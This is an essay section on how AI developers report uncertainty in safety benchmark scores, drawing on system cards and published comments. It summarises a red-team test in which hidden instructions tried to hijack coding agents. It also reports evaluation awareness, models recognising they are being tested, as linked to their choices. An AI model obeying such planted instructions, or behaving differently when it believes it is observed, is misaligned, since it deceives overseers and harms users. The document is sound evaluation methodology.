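### What developers report now

Published scores rarely account for this many errors. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. SWE-bench and Tau-bench report scores without intervals. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which ignores the choice of problems, and warned that the intervals could be too narrow.

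*AILuminate* (2025), which introduced version 1.0 of that benchmark, lists scores reported without their uncertainty among the ways a benchmark can fail. Its remedy is to display the uncertainty prominently. It also lists the risk that the evaluator makes more errors on some models than on others.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives margins of error for many of its safety scores. One test covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages.

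| Where the model was tested | Harmless answers, Opus 5 | Harmless answers, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| API, with no system prompt | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 94.67% (± 0.73) |
| claude.ai | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |

Opus 5 is ahead through the API and Fable 5.1 is ahead on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and both gaps are larger than the margins of error. More items would shrink those margins but would not show which model is safer in general. Anthropic publishes both results, which is much more informative than an average with a tiny error bar.

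Elsewhere in the same card, more items would help a great deal. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time (± 14) and its predecessor, Mythos 5, 54% (± 14). If these are 95% margins, each corresponds to about 47 independent conversations, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,000. That seems feasible because an AI model plays the user, provided that experts write more of the underlying scenarios. A new test of influence operations, for example, has 160 conversations but only 16 scenarios. If conversations from the same scenario correlated at 0.4, the 160 would give only as much precision as about 35 independent ones.

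The card gives no margin of error for other results. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests and Opus 5 refused 83.6%, based on 61 prompts with ten runs each. The 95% margin on the first figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 7 points, depending on how alike the ten runs are. The card often marks the best score in a table and notes that the marking ignores the margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, does describe slightly lower election-integrity results as within the margin of error in its summary.

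The Fable 5.1 card also includes a score that describes a combination of models instead of one. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether hidden instructions could hijack coding agents, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Anthropic's safety filters had sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though the filters may have left it the easier ones. A residualized safety score based on the 9.26% would mostly compare Opus 4.8's safety with Fable 5.1's capability. This isn't the rate users should expect either, because many of Anthropic's products also check incoming data for hidden instructions, which lowered the rate to 2.05% in this test. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually can't practise on their exact target or try so many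 times without risking detection.

For its broadest test of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, drawn from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A separate judge model scored the results. The company says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to measure well.

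None of these margins include the error that arises when models recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for the newer Mythos 5.2. The post criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

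Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2, as a set of voluntary practices for running and reporting benchmarks. Gringras points out that neither that guide nor the European Union's AI Act requires developers to repeat safety tests in a second answer format or inside a scaffold.
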